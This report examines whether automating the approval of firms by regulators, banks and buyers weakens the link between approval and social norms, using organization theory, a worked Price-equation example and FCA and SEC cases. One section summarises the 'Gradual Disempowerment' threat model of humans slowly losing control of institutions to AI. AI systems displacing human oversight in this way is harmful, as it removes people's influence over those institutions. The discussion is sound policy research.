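# Legitimacy as a check on firms when regulators, banks and buyers automate their judgments

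## What legitimacy is and why it matters who judges

Organizational legitimacy is the perception that an organization's conduct is proper by the norms of those who judge it. Sociologists and management scholars use the concept to explain why firms adopt structures and practices that add little to their output, and why firms in the same line of business come to resemble one another. A bank needs a licence, a builder needs credit, and a parts maker needs a place on a large manufacturer's supplier list. In each case someone outside the firm examines it and approves or refuses it, and a firm that is repeatedly refused will struggle to stay in business.

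For a long time, firms needed approval from people, such as inspectors, loan officers and purchasing managers. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do part of the examining and make some of the decisions. If the need for approval pushes firms towards what people consider proper, it matters whether that still happens when a program does the approving.

### Perception and approval

Most later work defines legitimacy as the sociologist Mark Suchman did in *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), as a general perception or assumption that an organization's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" within some socially constructed system of norms and beliefs. Suchman distinguished three grounds for it. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, moral legitimacy on its approval of the conduct itself, and cognitive legitimacy on people understanding what the organization is and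 no longer thinking to question it. In *Organizational Legitimacy* (2016), Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, including Suchman, shortened the definition to an organization's perceived appropriateness to a social system. They dropped "desirable" because it invites confusion with status and reputation.

Suchman's wording doesn't specify whose norms count. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, a driver who cared about the environment might have refused to buy from Exxon while another filled up there as usual. Exxon would then have been legitimate only to the second driver. So any claim about a firm's legitimacy must name the audience judging it, meaning the people or bodies whose approval gives the firm its licences, credit, contracts or custom.

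Firms have good reason to care about legitimacy. Deephouse and colleagues describe a policy in British Columbia, Canada, of granting access to timber only to contractors who could show acceptable safety standards in their own operations and those of their subcontractors. They also report that non-profit organizations in Toronto with endorsements and ties to other organizations survived at higher rates, and that US hospitals with more managerial and technical legitimacy were less likely to close. The Toronto result shows that outside approval is associated with survival, but not that perceived propriety was the cause, because endorsements and ties also bring money and contacts. The argument about automated judges needs little more than that association.

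Perceiving a firm as proper is different from deciding to lend to it. With human judges the two usually go together, since a loan officer who thinks a firm disreputable tends to turn it down. But a credit model can approve a firm whether or not anything inside the model amounts to perceiving the firm as proper. "Approval rule" is a neutral term for the mapping from the information a judge has about a firm to a yes or a no, which either a person or a program can apply.

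Human judges also leave most firms unexamined. Deephouse and colleagues point out that nobody could assess every organization they deal with in a day, and that no state has the resources to continually assess every organization on its territory. Most firms therefore pass because someone approved them in the past, and some prominent ones may get only token scrutiny. Software makes examination less expensive. If regulators and banks use it to check firms they used to pass unexamined, the content of the approval rule will affect more firms, and more often.

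### The person and the verdict

In *The “Macro” and the “Micro” of Legitimacy*, Alex Bitektine and Patrick Haack (2015) divide legitimacy into propriety, an individual's own judgment that an organization is acceptable, and validity, a group's apparent consensus that it is. A loan officer may privately find a payday lender distasteful and still approve its credit line because the bank, the regulator and the press all treat such lenders as ordinary businesses.

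Bitektine and Haack argue that validity dominates in settled times, for three reasons. Most people adopt the prevailing verdict because it saves effort. Those whose job requires independent judgment, such as auditors and some regulators, still rely on accepted norms, often in the form of a certification or an accounting standard, and so reach the same verdict. The few who reach a different one often keep quiet for fear of sanctions, but their disagreement can come out when the media, regulators and courts start to contradict each other. A later article, *Legitimacy Revisited*, accounts for this hidden disagreement by separating validity from consensus, the actual agreement among individual judgments. A verdict can therefore look settled even when many of the people who repeat it disagree.

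Bureaucrats and bankers don't judge by personal conscience alone, since much of what they apply came from outside. But Bitektine and Haack also insist that individuals form the judgments inside the government, the courts and the media. These officials, jurors, judges and journalists live among other people, pick up their norms and can depart from the accepted verdict, at some personal risk. Automation removes some of these individuals from the process.

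The norms a judge applies matter as much as whether the judge is human. Bitektine and Haack cite research in which investors ("Wall Street") drew on economics, the general public ("Main Street") drew on ethics, and the two groups reached different verdicts on the same firm. A bank staffed entirely by people may thus apply only a narrow set of society's norms.

### Why firms under the same judges grow alike

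In their 1983 paper *The Iron Cage Revisited*, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organizations in an established field become more similar even as their managers try to change them. They called this tendency institutional isomorphism and named three sources of it.

Coercive pressure comes from bodies on which an organization depends, and from the expectations of the wider culture. The British Columbia timber policy put this pressure on businesses by requiring every contractor who wanted timber to adopt the province's safety standards. DiMaggio and Powell's own example, recalled in the Stanford Graduate School of Business article *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, was the New York public television station WNET. The station relied on government money and, after deep budget cuts, felt pressure to conform to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington.

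Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, which managers handle by copying others. In the 1960s people said that nobody ever lost their job by buying IBM. Deephouse and colleagues use the saying to illustrate a choice so accepted that it needed no defence, but it also fits imitation, because a manager who could not compare computers could buy what other companies had bought.

Normative pressure comes from the professions. Accountants learn the same principles in training and take them from employer to employer, so unrelated companies keep their books in much the same way. "Normative" here refers to professional standards, which may differ from what the public thinks is right.

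These pressures pull firms towards whatever the powerful customer, the admired competitor or the profession favours, whether or not it is moral. If the provincial government had cared only about price, the same dependence would have led contractors to all charge low prices.

Judges also favour what they can read. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott used "legibility" to mean how far people, land and transactions appear in standard forms that a distant official can record and compare. Fixed surnames, uniform measures and maps of landholdings made populations easier to tax and conscript. Scott argued that such simplification left out local knowledge, sometimes with disastrous results. By extension, a firm is machine-legible when it presents itself in a form that software can parse and score without a person interpreting it.

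People also favor firms that are easy to classify. Thaler and colleagues (2026), in *Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy*, ran two survey experiments with a combined sample of 1,866 and found that perceived fit with a category predicted judgments of propriety more strongly and consistently than signs of authorization or endorsement did. The worry about AI judges therefore has to be that they find different firms easy to classify, or that they have less other information to use.

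### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Firms need the approval of a judging audience, such as regulators, lenders and large buyers, to operate and grow.
2. That approval reflects the norms that the judges apply.
3. Human judges hold, by and large, the norms of the society they live in.
4. AI judges may not hold those norms.
5. Therefore, as AI judges replace human ones, approval stops carrying society's norms into firms.

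The first premise has the best support, from the survival studies and from observation of how licences and credit work. The second is close to a definition, although Bitektine and Haack add that the norms a judge applies may differ from those the judge privately holds. The third is the weakest as a general statement, but the argument only requires human judges to be closer to society's norms than their automated replacements are, even if the human judges are themselves quite far from those norms.

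The conclusion is too strong as it stands. "May not hold" implies only that approval may stop reflecting the norms, and predicting that it will requires evidence about what AI judges reward. They might well reward some of the right things, because language models learn from human writing and the people who build or buy an automated judge choose what it should look for. In measurable terms, the argument predicts a weaker norm link, the covariance across firms between winning approval and respecting a norm that people hold.

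The argument also assumes, without saying so, that norms reach the firm through the judge, when they can reach it through the written criterion instead. A program that checks contractors' safety certificates applies the province's norm about safe logging as faithfully as a clerk would, and perhaps with less favouritism. But the program lacks discretion, the room to depart from the criterion in a particular case. A clerk might know that a contractor with perfect certificates had injured three workers last winter. The argument is therefore strongest where the written criterion is vague, incomplete or out of date, and weakest where a legislature has spelled out the norm in full and firms cannot easily fake compliance.

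### Human staff as a tether

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest defence of the third premise. It argues that humanity could gradually lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state, without AI systems suddenly seizing power. According to the paper, explicit actions such as voting and consumer choice help keep these three systems roughly in line with what people want. So does the systems' reliance on human labour and thought, which keeps them from straying too far from human needs. The paper considers this implicit influence easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

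Their account of the state is the part most relevant to automated judges. Human officials staff every level of a bureaucracy, they write, and use discretion in applying even rigid laws. Soldiers and police can refuse orders. This human presence keeps institutions "at least somewhat tethered to human needs and values". As a precedent for what happens when a state depends less on its citizens, they point to rentier states, whose governments live on oil or similar revenues, rely less on taxes and can be less responsive to the people they govern. On the economic side, they expect firms to hand AI systems more decisions about investment and the choice of suppliers. Large buyers act as judges when they choose suppliers.

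Kulveit and colleagues also argue that once AI systems create, spread and select cultural works, the works that these systems easily understand and transmit may do better than others. They make a related suggestion about laws that favour machine-compatibility over human understanding. Extending this selection argument to firms is a short further step, because lenders and buyers select among firms more directly than readers select among stories.

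The argument about legitimacy is narrower than the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which concerns the displacement of people across nearly all of society's functions and ends in a possible existential catastrophe. The legitimacy argument requires only that AI systems take over enough of the decisions about which firms to approve, and it predicts a change in which firms prosper. It could be right even if people kept most of their jobs and votes. Both arguments rely mainly on history and analogy to show that dependence on people keeps institutions serving them. Kulveit and colleagues concede that many of society's systems have no external reference point against which to measure how well they serve people. The effect may be easier to study in the approval of firms, since a researcher can compare the firms that a human judge and an automated judge would approve from the same files.

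### The nearest work in organization theory

Organization theorists have written about AI and conformity, but mostly about AI used inside the firm. The work closest to this report's subject is *Algorithmic isomorphism* (2025), a working paper from the Spanish business school Esade. It defines algorithmic isomorphism as a process in which deep learning algorithms, in place of human agency, determine the forms organizations take. The paper argues that as AI becomes available to everyone and produces knowledge without human involvement, organizations that rely on it will come to behave alike.

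Endacott and Leonardi, in *Artificial Intelligence as an Endogenous Mechanism of Institutional Isomorphism*, describe how that could happen in daily work. An AI tool learns from the pooled data of all its users and picks the action most likely to suit the average one. When someone starts an email with "I hope", the tool suggests the usual ending, and a greeting meant for a particular reader becomes the standard phrase. If the same happens in scheduling, hiring and staffing, companies move towards the same average practices without having looked at each other. Endacott and Leonardi call this endogenous isomorphism to distinguish it from DiMaggio and Powell's three pressures, which all begin with actors outside the organization.

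The legitimacy argument concerns outside actors, such as regulators, banks and buyers, that automate their judgments of a firm. A firm that used no AI itself would still feel the pressure if its bank and its largest customer both used models to vet it. If the firm also uses AI, it may be hard to tell whether it changed because its own software suggested the change or because a lender's software rewarded it.

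In *The Participation Game*, Kennedy and Phillips (2023) expect AI systems to go beyond compiling data on organizational performance and to join human analysts in social evaluation and in setting standards. They say this will require new ways of thinking about legitimacy and reputation. Their example is the rise of environmental, social and governance criteria, which changed which companies had good reputations and led companies to adopt new practices. They leave open which way the criteria would move once AI systems helped set them. The full argument, from human norms to automated judges to changes in firms, appears to have no canonical statement. Its first two premises come from organization theory and the third from Kulveit and colleagues, while the fourth depends on experiments with AI evaluators.

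*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses "legitimacy" in a different sense, to mean a widespread belief, among those subject to a power, that its exercise is rightful. The paper examines whether the public accepts rule by AI systems, and proposes legal remedies for cases where it does not. There, people judge the AI system, whereas in the argument about firms the AI system judges the firms. Whether people accept a system is a separate matter from how well it judges firms. People might fully accept automated lending as fair and lawful while the model kept approving loans to firms that mistreat their workers. They might also resent a procurement system as faceless and unaccountable even though it chose the same decent suppliers as a careful human buyer would have.

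## How approval carries human norms into firms

Approval can spread a norm among firms in two ways. Firms that respect the norm may win approval more often and so outgrow the others, or firms that used to ignore it may start to respect it because they want approval. In 1970 the geneticist George Price published an equation for use in evolutionary biology that keeps these two effects apart:

Δz̄ = Cov(w,z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

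Applied to firms, z is a firm's respect for some norm, such as keeping its workers safe. In the simplest case, z is 1 for a firm that respects the norm and 0 for one that doesn't, so the average, z̄, is the share of firms that respect it, and Δz̄ is the change in that share over one round of judging. w is a firm's growth after the judge's decision, calculated as its size after the round divided by its size before, and w̄ is the average of w. Δz is the change in a single firm's conduct, and E means the average over all firms.

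The selection term, Cov(w,z)/w̄, is positive when firms that respect the norm grow more than the others. It can raise the share even if no firm changes its behavior. The other term, E(wΔz)/w̄, measures changes within firms, weighted by each firm's growth, so a reform adds nothing if the firm then closes. The equation is an accounting identity, so it holds whatever the causes are. Here it shows where automation could make a difference.

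The norm link is the covariance of z with approval, while Cov(w,z) is the covariance of z with growth. If approved firms grow by a factor g₁, refused firms grow by a factor g₀, and nothing else affects growth, then Cov(w,z) is the norm link multiplied by (g₁ − g₀). A bank's refusal barely slows the growth of a firm that can pay for everything out of its own profits, so g₁ − g₀ is small for such firms, and even a bank with excellent judgment would have little effect on them.

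### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, there are 100 firms of equal size, 50 of which respect the norm. Approved firms keep their size, refused firms close, and for now no firm changes its conduct.

Human judges approve 80% of the firms that respect the norm and 40% of the rest. That leaves 40 respecting firms and 20 others, so the respecting share rises from 50% to 66.7%. The covariance is 0.40 − (0.60 × 0.50) = 0.10, and dividing it by the average growth of 0.60 gives the same rise of 16.7 percentage points.

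An automated judge that replaces the human ones might assess only documents, approving 80% of well-documented firms and 40% of others. Respecting firms tend to keep better records, so 70% of them are well documented, against 30% of the rest. The automated judge therefore approves 34 respecting firms and 26 others, and respecting firms make up only 56.7% of those approved. It approves 60 firms in all, as many as the human judges did, so leniency does not explain the lower share.

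| Illustrative case | Respecting firms approved | Other firms approved | Norm link | Respecting share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges who see conduct | 80% | 40% | 0.10 | 66.7% |
| Automated judge, respecting firms better documented | 68% | 52% | 0.04 | 56.7% |
| Automated judge, every firm well documented | 80% | 80% | 0 | 50% |
| Automated judge, respecting firms worse documented | 56% | 64% | −0.02 | 46.7% |

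With the automated judge, the gap in approval rates between respecting and other firms is 16 percentage points, compared with 40 for the human judges. It is 16 because the judge approves firms with good documents 40 points more often than firms without them, and good documents are 40 points more common among respecting firms, so the gap is 40% of 40 points. If good documents were equally common in both groups, the gap would disappear, however heavily the judge weighed them. This is the third case in the table, and it could arise if AI made such documents easy for every firm to write. A stricter judge wouldn't help, because even if it approved only half of the well-documented firms, it would still refuse respecting and other firms at the same rate.

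The sign turns negative when respecting firms have the worse documents. In the last case, 40% of respecting firms are well documented, compared with 60% of the rest, and the respecting firms' share falls to 46.7%. This could happen if a small contractor spent its money on guard rails and had little left for paperwork, while a competitor with a bad injury record hired compliance staff because it expected questions. The example can't show how common such cases are.

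A weak but positive link between respecting a norm and winning approval may not sustain the norm if it is costly enough that many firms drop it. If no firms dropped it, the share respecting it would still rise. Over three rounds at the same approval rates, it would go from 50% to 88.9% under human judges and to 69.1% under the automated judge. But suppose that after each round one in ten respecting firms stops respecting the norm. The share then settles at 80% under the human judges and at 57.5% under the automated one. If one in four stops, the share can still hold at 50% under the human judges, but it dwindles towards zero under the automated one.

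### Firms changing themselves

In the earlier example, the human judges approved 20 firms despite their conduct. If five of these firms adopt the norm before the next round, 45 of the 60 surviving firms respect it, which raises the share from 66.7% to 75%. This increase of 8.3 percentage points is the second term of the equation.

Under the human judges, firms have a reason to improve their conduct, because doing so raises their chance of approval from 40% to 80%. Under the automated judge, a firm gains the full 40 points by improving only its documents and nothing by improving only its conduct. So automation can remove the reward for behaving better even while firms that behave well still win approval more often. A study that looked only at which firms won approval in the first year would miss this.

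The automated judge does, however, reward better conduct when that conduct produces its own records, as when training workers produces training logs. How strongly it rewards that conduct depends on how hard the logs are to fake.

Some scholars doubt that human disapproval changes firms much. Boersma argues in *Organizational legitimacy and legitimizing myths* that the risk of reputational damage does not effectively change corporate behaviour, and that critics who still rely on market pressure may have accepted beliefs that protect the existing hierarchy. This is a serious doubt about the influence of consumers and the press, but it applies less to a regulator that can withhold a licence, because a firm can wait out bad publicity more easily than it can operate illegally.

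### Discretion as a channel

The human judges in the example respond to conduct, which no file fully records. Real officials can do that only if they learn things the file leaves out and have the discretion to act on them. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) described how much discretion they have, arguing that teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges in effect make public policy because their individual decisions add up to what an agency does.

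Long rulebooks don't necessarily reduce this room for judgment. Lipsky observed that the regulations of most welfare departments were so long and changed so often that staff could be expected to follow only the basics. Police officers could not arrest everyone they saw commit an infraction. Federal civil-rights compliance officers, whose work comes closest to regulating firms, had so many duties and so few resources that they set their own priorities.

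Lipsky thought discretion would last because some situations are too complicated for programmed instructions and others require a response to the particular person. He wrote that society wants impartial agencies but also, to a degree, "compassion for special circumstances". He added that discretion makes clients believe the official can help them, which supports the legitimacy of the welfare state. In his view, society was not ready to let machines and programmed formats make decisions about people.

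He was writing about pupils, defendants and welfare claimants. A company has a weaker claim to compassion than a child does, and people may mind less if a program turns a company down. The point about complexity carries over to companies better than the one about compassion. An inspector who notices that workers fall silent when the manager walks in can stay another hour and ask more questions, even though no inspection form has a place to record the silence.

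Suppose every firm has good documents, so the automated judge approves 40 firms that respect the norm and 40 that ignore it. An inspector then visits all 80 and blocks a quarter of the firms that ignore the norm. The share of approved firms that respect it rises from 50% to 57.1%, even though the documents no longer distinguish the two groups. If the inspector instead blocks a quarter of each group out of whim or prejudice, 20 firms close and the share stays at 50%. If the inspector takes bribes, the share could fall, because firms with something to hide have the most reason to pay.

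Discretion therefore helps approval carry norms into firms only to the extent that officials use it to respond to firms' conduct. Lipsky gave reasons to doubt that they always do. At best, he wrote, overloaded staff find benign ways of processing people in bulk, and at worst they give in to favouritism and stereotyping. Chang and Brewer (2022) point out that he originally traced discretion to officials coping with administrative dilemmas rather than to their own values. An inspector with 40 sites to visit may cope by reading the paperwork instead of visiting, which is roughly what the automated judge does.

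Discretion also lets staff resist orders they consider illegitimate. Lipsky's examples were teachers assigned to compensatory education programmes they didn't believe in and police officers who could no longer arrest derelicts for alcoholism. In both cases the policy was arguably more humane than the resistance. The same discretion might lead a permit officer to stall an application that a minister wanted approved for a friend. Automation would remove this resistance to both good and bad orders.

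How much would be lost depends on the task. Lipsky noted that some work with the public, such as handling gun permit applications, involves little discretion. Managers may also have already removed some discretion from the work. *Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* reports some commentators' view that procedures, budgets and surveillance have left front-line welfare staff with no discretion, but contrasts this view with the continuing success of Lipsky's book. Where those commentators are right, a program would replace staff who already had no discretion.

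### Banks, regulators and the press

Research on banking offers direct evidence of how people judge firms. Deephouse (1996), in *Does isomorphism legitimate?*, tested whether commercial banks with strategies like those of other banks had more legitimacy with bank regulators and the media. Resemblance was related to legitimacy with both audiences, even after he controlled for each bank's age, size and performance. Without those controls, the relationship might have appeared only because large, old and profitable banks were both more conventional and more respected.

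Deephouse and Carter (2005) returned to US commercial banks and distinguished legitimacy from reputation, which depends on comparing organizations with one another. They again found that resembling other banks improved a bank's legitimacy.

Approval also affected what banks could do. Deephouse and colleagues recall from the 1996 study that sanctions by regulators restricted some banks' ability to make certain types of loans. In *Media Reputation as a Strategic Resource*, Deephouse (2000) concluded that media reputation, the overall evaluation of a firm presented in the media, increases the performance of commercial banks. Together, these results link conformity to approval and approval to growth, though in separate studies.

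These findings are good evidence that human judges reward conformity, but part of the association between unusual strategies and sanctions might run the other way. A bank barred from making certain loans could end up with an unusual strategy because of the sanction.

The larger limitation is that z in these studies measures resemblance to other banks, which may or may not coincide with a norm the public holds. Depositors want their money to be safe, and an unusual loan portfolio can be a sign that it isn't. But when most banks are lending heavily against overpriced property, a conventional bank is reckless too, and a judge who rewards resemblance will approve it. An automated examiner trained on past regulatory decisions might well reward resemblance just as strongly. Automation could therefore leave the covariance intact for conventional strategy, and the argument about lost norms would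 have to rest on other traits.

### Ceremony before automation

A much less flattering theory of human judges would also predict that they reward banks for resembling other banks, regardless of performance. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organizations adopt the departments, professions and procedures that society regards as rational, and gain legitimacy and resources by doing so whether or not their work improves. They called the beliefs behind these structures myths because people take them for granted without checking the results.

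The approved structure often gets in the way of the work, so organizations separate the two, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. The formal structure stays in place for outsiders to see, while staff get the job done informally. A company puts up No Smoking signs to avoid a charge of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces them. It commissions econometric analyses that reassure investors even if nobody reads, understands or believes them. Prestigious structures also impress lenders and so improve an organization's credit position.

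According to Meyer and Rowan, the accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government agencies that judge an organization cooperate with it by accepting its credentials and vague goals at face value. Inspection would violate the assumption that everyone is acting competently and in good faith, and it might uncover something that damages confidence in the organization.

If this describes human judges in general, they belong in the second row of the table, not the first, because they approve firms on their documents and structures. Replacing them with software would then leave the share at 56.7%. The objection refutes any version of the argument that assumes human approval used to track conduct closely. Anyone who claims that automation will weaken the norm link has to show that the link existed for the norm and the audience in question.

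Meyer and Rowan placed organizations along a range according to how much they depend on ceremony. Schools and government bureaucracies, whose results are difficult to appraise, sit towards the ceremonial end. At the other end are producers under strong output controls, whose success often depends on efficiency. Meyer and Rowan noted that customers and governments can inspect each car, whereas legal action cannot so easily discredit a high school graduate. But inspecting a car reveals nothing about how its maker treats its workers. For norms about conduct inside the factory, approval of a manufacturer may rest on ceremony as much as approval of a school does.

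Ceremony can also carry a norm. Meyer and Rowan denied that the confidence it creates is fraudulent, since people who commit themselves to the formal structure also commit themselves to "making things work out backstage". They took no position on whether such organizations serve society well overall. A firm that hires a safety officer to impress its insurer employs someone whose job is to care about safety, and who may start to insist on it. A firm that generates a safety manual instead gains no such employee. Hiring also costs money, which may deter some of the firms with the least interest in safety. So even a largely ceremonial norm link has some effect that could be lost, which in the example is the difference between 56.7% and 50%.

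The theory also gives a reason to expect some automated judges to do better than people. Human judges avoid looking closely partly out of tact, which software doesn't need. Suppose an automated judge read injury records instead of policy documents, and that 90% of respecting firms but only 10% of the others had good injury records. With the same approval rates of 80% and 40%, the respecting share would reach 63.3%. That is below the 66.7% reached when human judges see conduct, but well above the 56.7% reached when they accept ceremony. Whether automation weakens the norm link therefore depends as much on what the judge reads as on whether the judge is human.

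Meyer and Rowan supported their account with propositions and illustrations, but did not measure how closely approval tracked conduct. They suggested an experiment to test how much banks would lend to organizations that differed only in how far they had adopted accepted structures and how established those structures were. Running it with both loan officers and lending models would show whether ceremony affects human or automated decisions more. The experiment would leave out what loan officers learn by visiting the premises, so it would tend to understate how strongly approval ties firms to human norms when human judges use their discretion well.

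## How much compliance review and purchasing AI now does

The argument about lost norms assumes that AI judges are replacing human ones. Whether they are depends on what counts as judging, because a regulator can give software a lot of work and still make every decision itself.

### A ladder of delegation

When a builder applies for a licence, for example, software can do five kinds of work on the application, and each leaves people with less control over the approval rule.

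1. Collecting data: the software gathers the builder's accounts, accident reports and earlier applications, and an official reads them.
2. Flagging cases: it picks out the applications that look unusual, and officials examine those first, or examine only those.
3. Recommending: it proposes a yes or a no with reasons, which an official accepts or overrules.
4. Deciding: it grants or refuses the licence, and an official sees the case only if the builder appeals.
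5. Writing the criteria: it settles what builders must show to get a licence at all.

*The Mills Review* (Mills 2026), a study of AI in retail financial services for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), uses a similar scale but describes each level by the human's role. At the operator level, a person uses AI as a tool, and at the collaborator level, the person plans and acts with it. At the consultant level, AI recommends and the person decides. At the approver level, AI prepares an action and the person authorises it. At the observer level, which corresponds to "deciding" on the ladder, AI acts continuously within agreed limits and the person monitors the results. The review's scale has no level at which AI sets the limits.

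Software can have more influence than its place on the ladder suggests. If it only flags cases, but officials examine only the flagged ones, it has in effect passed everyone else. Software can also end up shaping the criteria without anyone assigning it that task. If an official tells a language model to recommend refusing builders with "poor safety practices", the model has to work out what counts as poor.

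A signature is also weak evidence that a person made the decision. Mills's glossary distinguishes a human in the loop, who must review or approve an output before anyone acts on it, from meaningful human control, which requires real understanding and the authority to intervene. An official who approves 200 recommendations a day is in the loop but may well lack meaningful control.

### Britain's “agentic regulator”

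The FCA authorises financial firms to operate in the UK and supervises how they behave. In March 2026 it announced, in its 2026/27 work programme, that it was building an AI tool to speed up authorisations. It had also tested generative AI on the documents firms send in, and was about to start using it in both authorisations and supervision. It planned to try out automated data feeds between firms and its own systems. It said its staff would remain central to decision-making.

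Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, presented a broader plan that October in the speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). The FCA now intends to become an “agentic regulator” by using AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. According to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*, the aim is to automate more supervisory work and intervene sooner when a problem appears.

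According to the National Law Review (2026), the FCA is building AI tools to oversee the 60,000 legal and accounting firms that enter its anti-money-laundering remit in 2028. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* puts the number of firms whose conduct the FCA already regulates at about 35,500, so the total will rise to about 95,500, or 2.7 times as many. The new firms will face narrower supervision than banks do, but the FCA kept its budgeted headcount flat for 2026/27. Unless it hires many more people before 2028, most of the new firms will rarely deal with a human supervisor.

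Professional bodies, such as the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, now do much of the supervision of these firms. An accountant whose books are reviewed by another accountant is under the professional pressure that DiMaggio and Powell described. The 2028 transfer of supervision to the FCA would weaken that pressure even if the FCA used no AI, so a researcher who later found these firms behaving differently could not assume that AI was the cause.

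The other system is a "first responder" agent for about 9,000 small firms that report transactions in wholesale markets. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, has presented it as a way to tackle market abuse faster. The FCA receives a billion rows of market data a day, more than any staff could read, so the agent mostly does work that people never did. The agent is flagging if it only raises an alarm, but it would be deciding if it also sent a firm questions and closed the case when the answers looked satisfactory.

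Mills recommends that the FCA develop AI for its own firm-by-firm work to the consultant and approver levels, but not the observer level, with human supervisors responsible for key decisions. Agents could sort submissions, test a firm's evidence against what supervisors expect, draft requests for information and log unresolved issues. At the approver level, they could also prepare supervisory actions for a person to authorise. Mills leaves the decision on these recommendations to the FCA's board and executives.

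The limit doesn't cover every decision. Mills would have people decide on intervention and enforcement, but nobody has to sign off on leaving a firm alone. He also suggests automating routine, lower-risk processes. That makes sense for a change of address, but a simple application from an ordinary-looking firm might also count as routine, and then software would grant approvals while people handled refusals. Approvals and refusals matter equally for the norm link, since the covariance falls whether a judge refuses a good firm or passes a bad one.

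Mills also leaves engagement with firms to people, except for what he calls agent-to-agent communication, in which the regulator's agent would exchange information directly with the firm's. At present, a firm assembles its evidence and answers follow-up questions, and a supervisor may notice evasive answers. Two programs exchanging structured data would probably be faster and more consistent, but the supervisor would have fewer chances to notice things missing from the data. Lipsky's officials learned what the file left out by noticing such things.

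The case for the plan is still strong. Mills points out that some harms can't be seen from inside any single firm. If many lenders use the same model and an update changes its behaviour, each may see only a faint signal, and a supervisor who visits them one at a time may also miss the pattern. Software that compares outcomes across all of them could catch harm that human judges would have missed. Mills told the Financial Times that regulators must adopt AI themselves to keep pace with change in the industry, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026). Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that Rusu gave members of parliament another reason, which is that financial crime costs the UK about £15 billion a year.

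In its October guidance, the FCA tells firms that a human in the loop is an important safeguard but that they should not rely too heavily on that person to prevent bad outcomes, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). If the model keeps producing errors, the firm should consider changing it or using it differently. Mills wants the FCA's own AI to meet the standards the FCA sets for firms, so the same warning applies to an FCA supervisor authorising a queue of prepared actions.

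### Examinations in the United States and India

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sends examiners to check investment advisers, brokers and other financial businesses, of which it counts more than 34,000 (SEC, 2026). Its examination priorities for fiscal 2027, released on 23 October 2026, refer often to "super intelligence". The National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* explains that an executive order led the agency to use this phrase for ordinary AI. Much of what the priorities say about it concerns firms' own use of AI, such as whether an adviser's claims about its algorithms are accurate.

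The introduction, however, covers the examiners' own tools. The law firm Proskauer, in *A “Super Intelligent” SEC Examination?* (2026), reports that the Division of Examinations describes a sustained effort to bring AI into examinations and risk assessment, but names no tools and gives no dates. The agency's latest public list of AI uses, from 2025, shows that the division had by then deployed software that searched filings, matched names and looked for signs of manipulation in certain accounts. Another tool, in use since 2015, predicts which entities have certain risk characteristics.

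Most of the generative tools on the list were not yet in use. They included an assistant to help staff analyse examiners' notes, a chatbot to answer questions about internal procedures, and a search tool to summarise public websites. All of these collect or organise information, and none would issue a finding against a firm.

The larger change may be in how much examiners read. Firms often hand over tens of thousands of pages and, Proskauer notes, rarely learn how much of it anyone looked at. A tool could compare what an adviser told investors in several generations of funds with its compliance manual and its records of who got which investment. It might find decisions that fit the manual but break a promise to one fund's investors. Automation would then tie approval more closely to the old human norm of keeping one's word to clients, because examiners could see conduct where they once had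 time only to sample documents. The comparison could also produce false alarms, and Proskauer advises firms to be ready to supply context that the tool lacked.

AI may also affect whom the SEC examines. WilmerHale's *SEC 2027 Exam Priorities* (2026) mentions an "examination projection model" meant to improve how the division allocates staff by risk. Choosing where to look is a form of discretion, as it was for Lipsky's civil-rights officers, and the model would take over part of that choice.

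A hypothetical agency oversees 10,000 firms, of which 1,000 cheat their customers, and its staff can examine 500 a year. If the staff choose at random, they will examine about 50 of the cheats. Software could instead choose the 500 by looking for inconsistencies in public filings. If cheats file carelessly, half of the chosen firms might be cheats, or 250. If cheats take special care over their filings, the software might choose only 25 of them, fewer than random selection would. In all three versions, the staff decide every case they open, and the other 9,500 firms pass without anyone looking at them.

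In 2024 Madhabi Puri Buch, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Board of India (Sebi), said the regulator was developing an AI tool to help process the documents that companies file before they first sell shares to the public. A company needs Sebi's observations on its draft before it can go ahead, so this work affects which companies raise money and how soon. Checking a draft for missing disclosures counts as collecting and flagging. If the tool also drafted the observations, it would be recommending, and an official short of time might make few changes.

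### What the adoption surveys count

Surveys of AI in financial regulation seem to contradict each other. A 2026 University of Cambridge survey found that two in ten authorities were at an advanced stage of adoption. The Cambridge SupTech Lab, which studies the technology that supervisors use, found widespread use of generative AI at only 2% of authorities. The trade publication Central Banking has reported figures from 24% to more than 75% for the share of institutions using any AI.

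The differences shrink when the definitions are compared. Suppose a central bank forecasts inflation with machine learning and has given ten employees a chatbot to try. It uses AI, so it belongs in Central Banking's count. It doesn't use generative AI widely, so it falls outside the SupTech Lab's 2%, and few people would call its adoption advanced. Its forecasting model also isn't used to judge firms. “Any AI” is therefore the least useful of the three measures for the argument about legitimacy, though it gives the most dramatic numbers.

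The 2026 Cambridge survey also found that 65% of regulators and 63% of industry were building on external foundation models, the large general-purpose models that a few companies train and others adapt. These figures measure where the models come from, and a regulator with only a small pilot could be counted. Still, if a bank writes its compliance report with one company's model and the regulator reviews the report with the same model, any quirk in the model affects both sides. Mills raises a related worry that shared models in finance could produce correlated behaviour and common points of failure.

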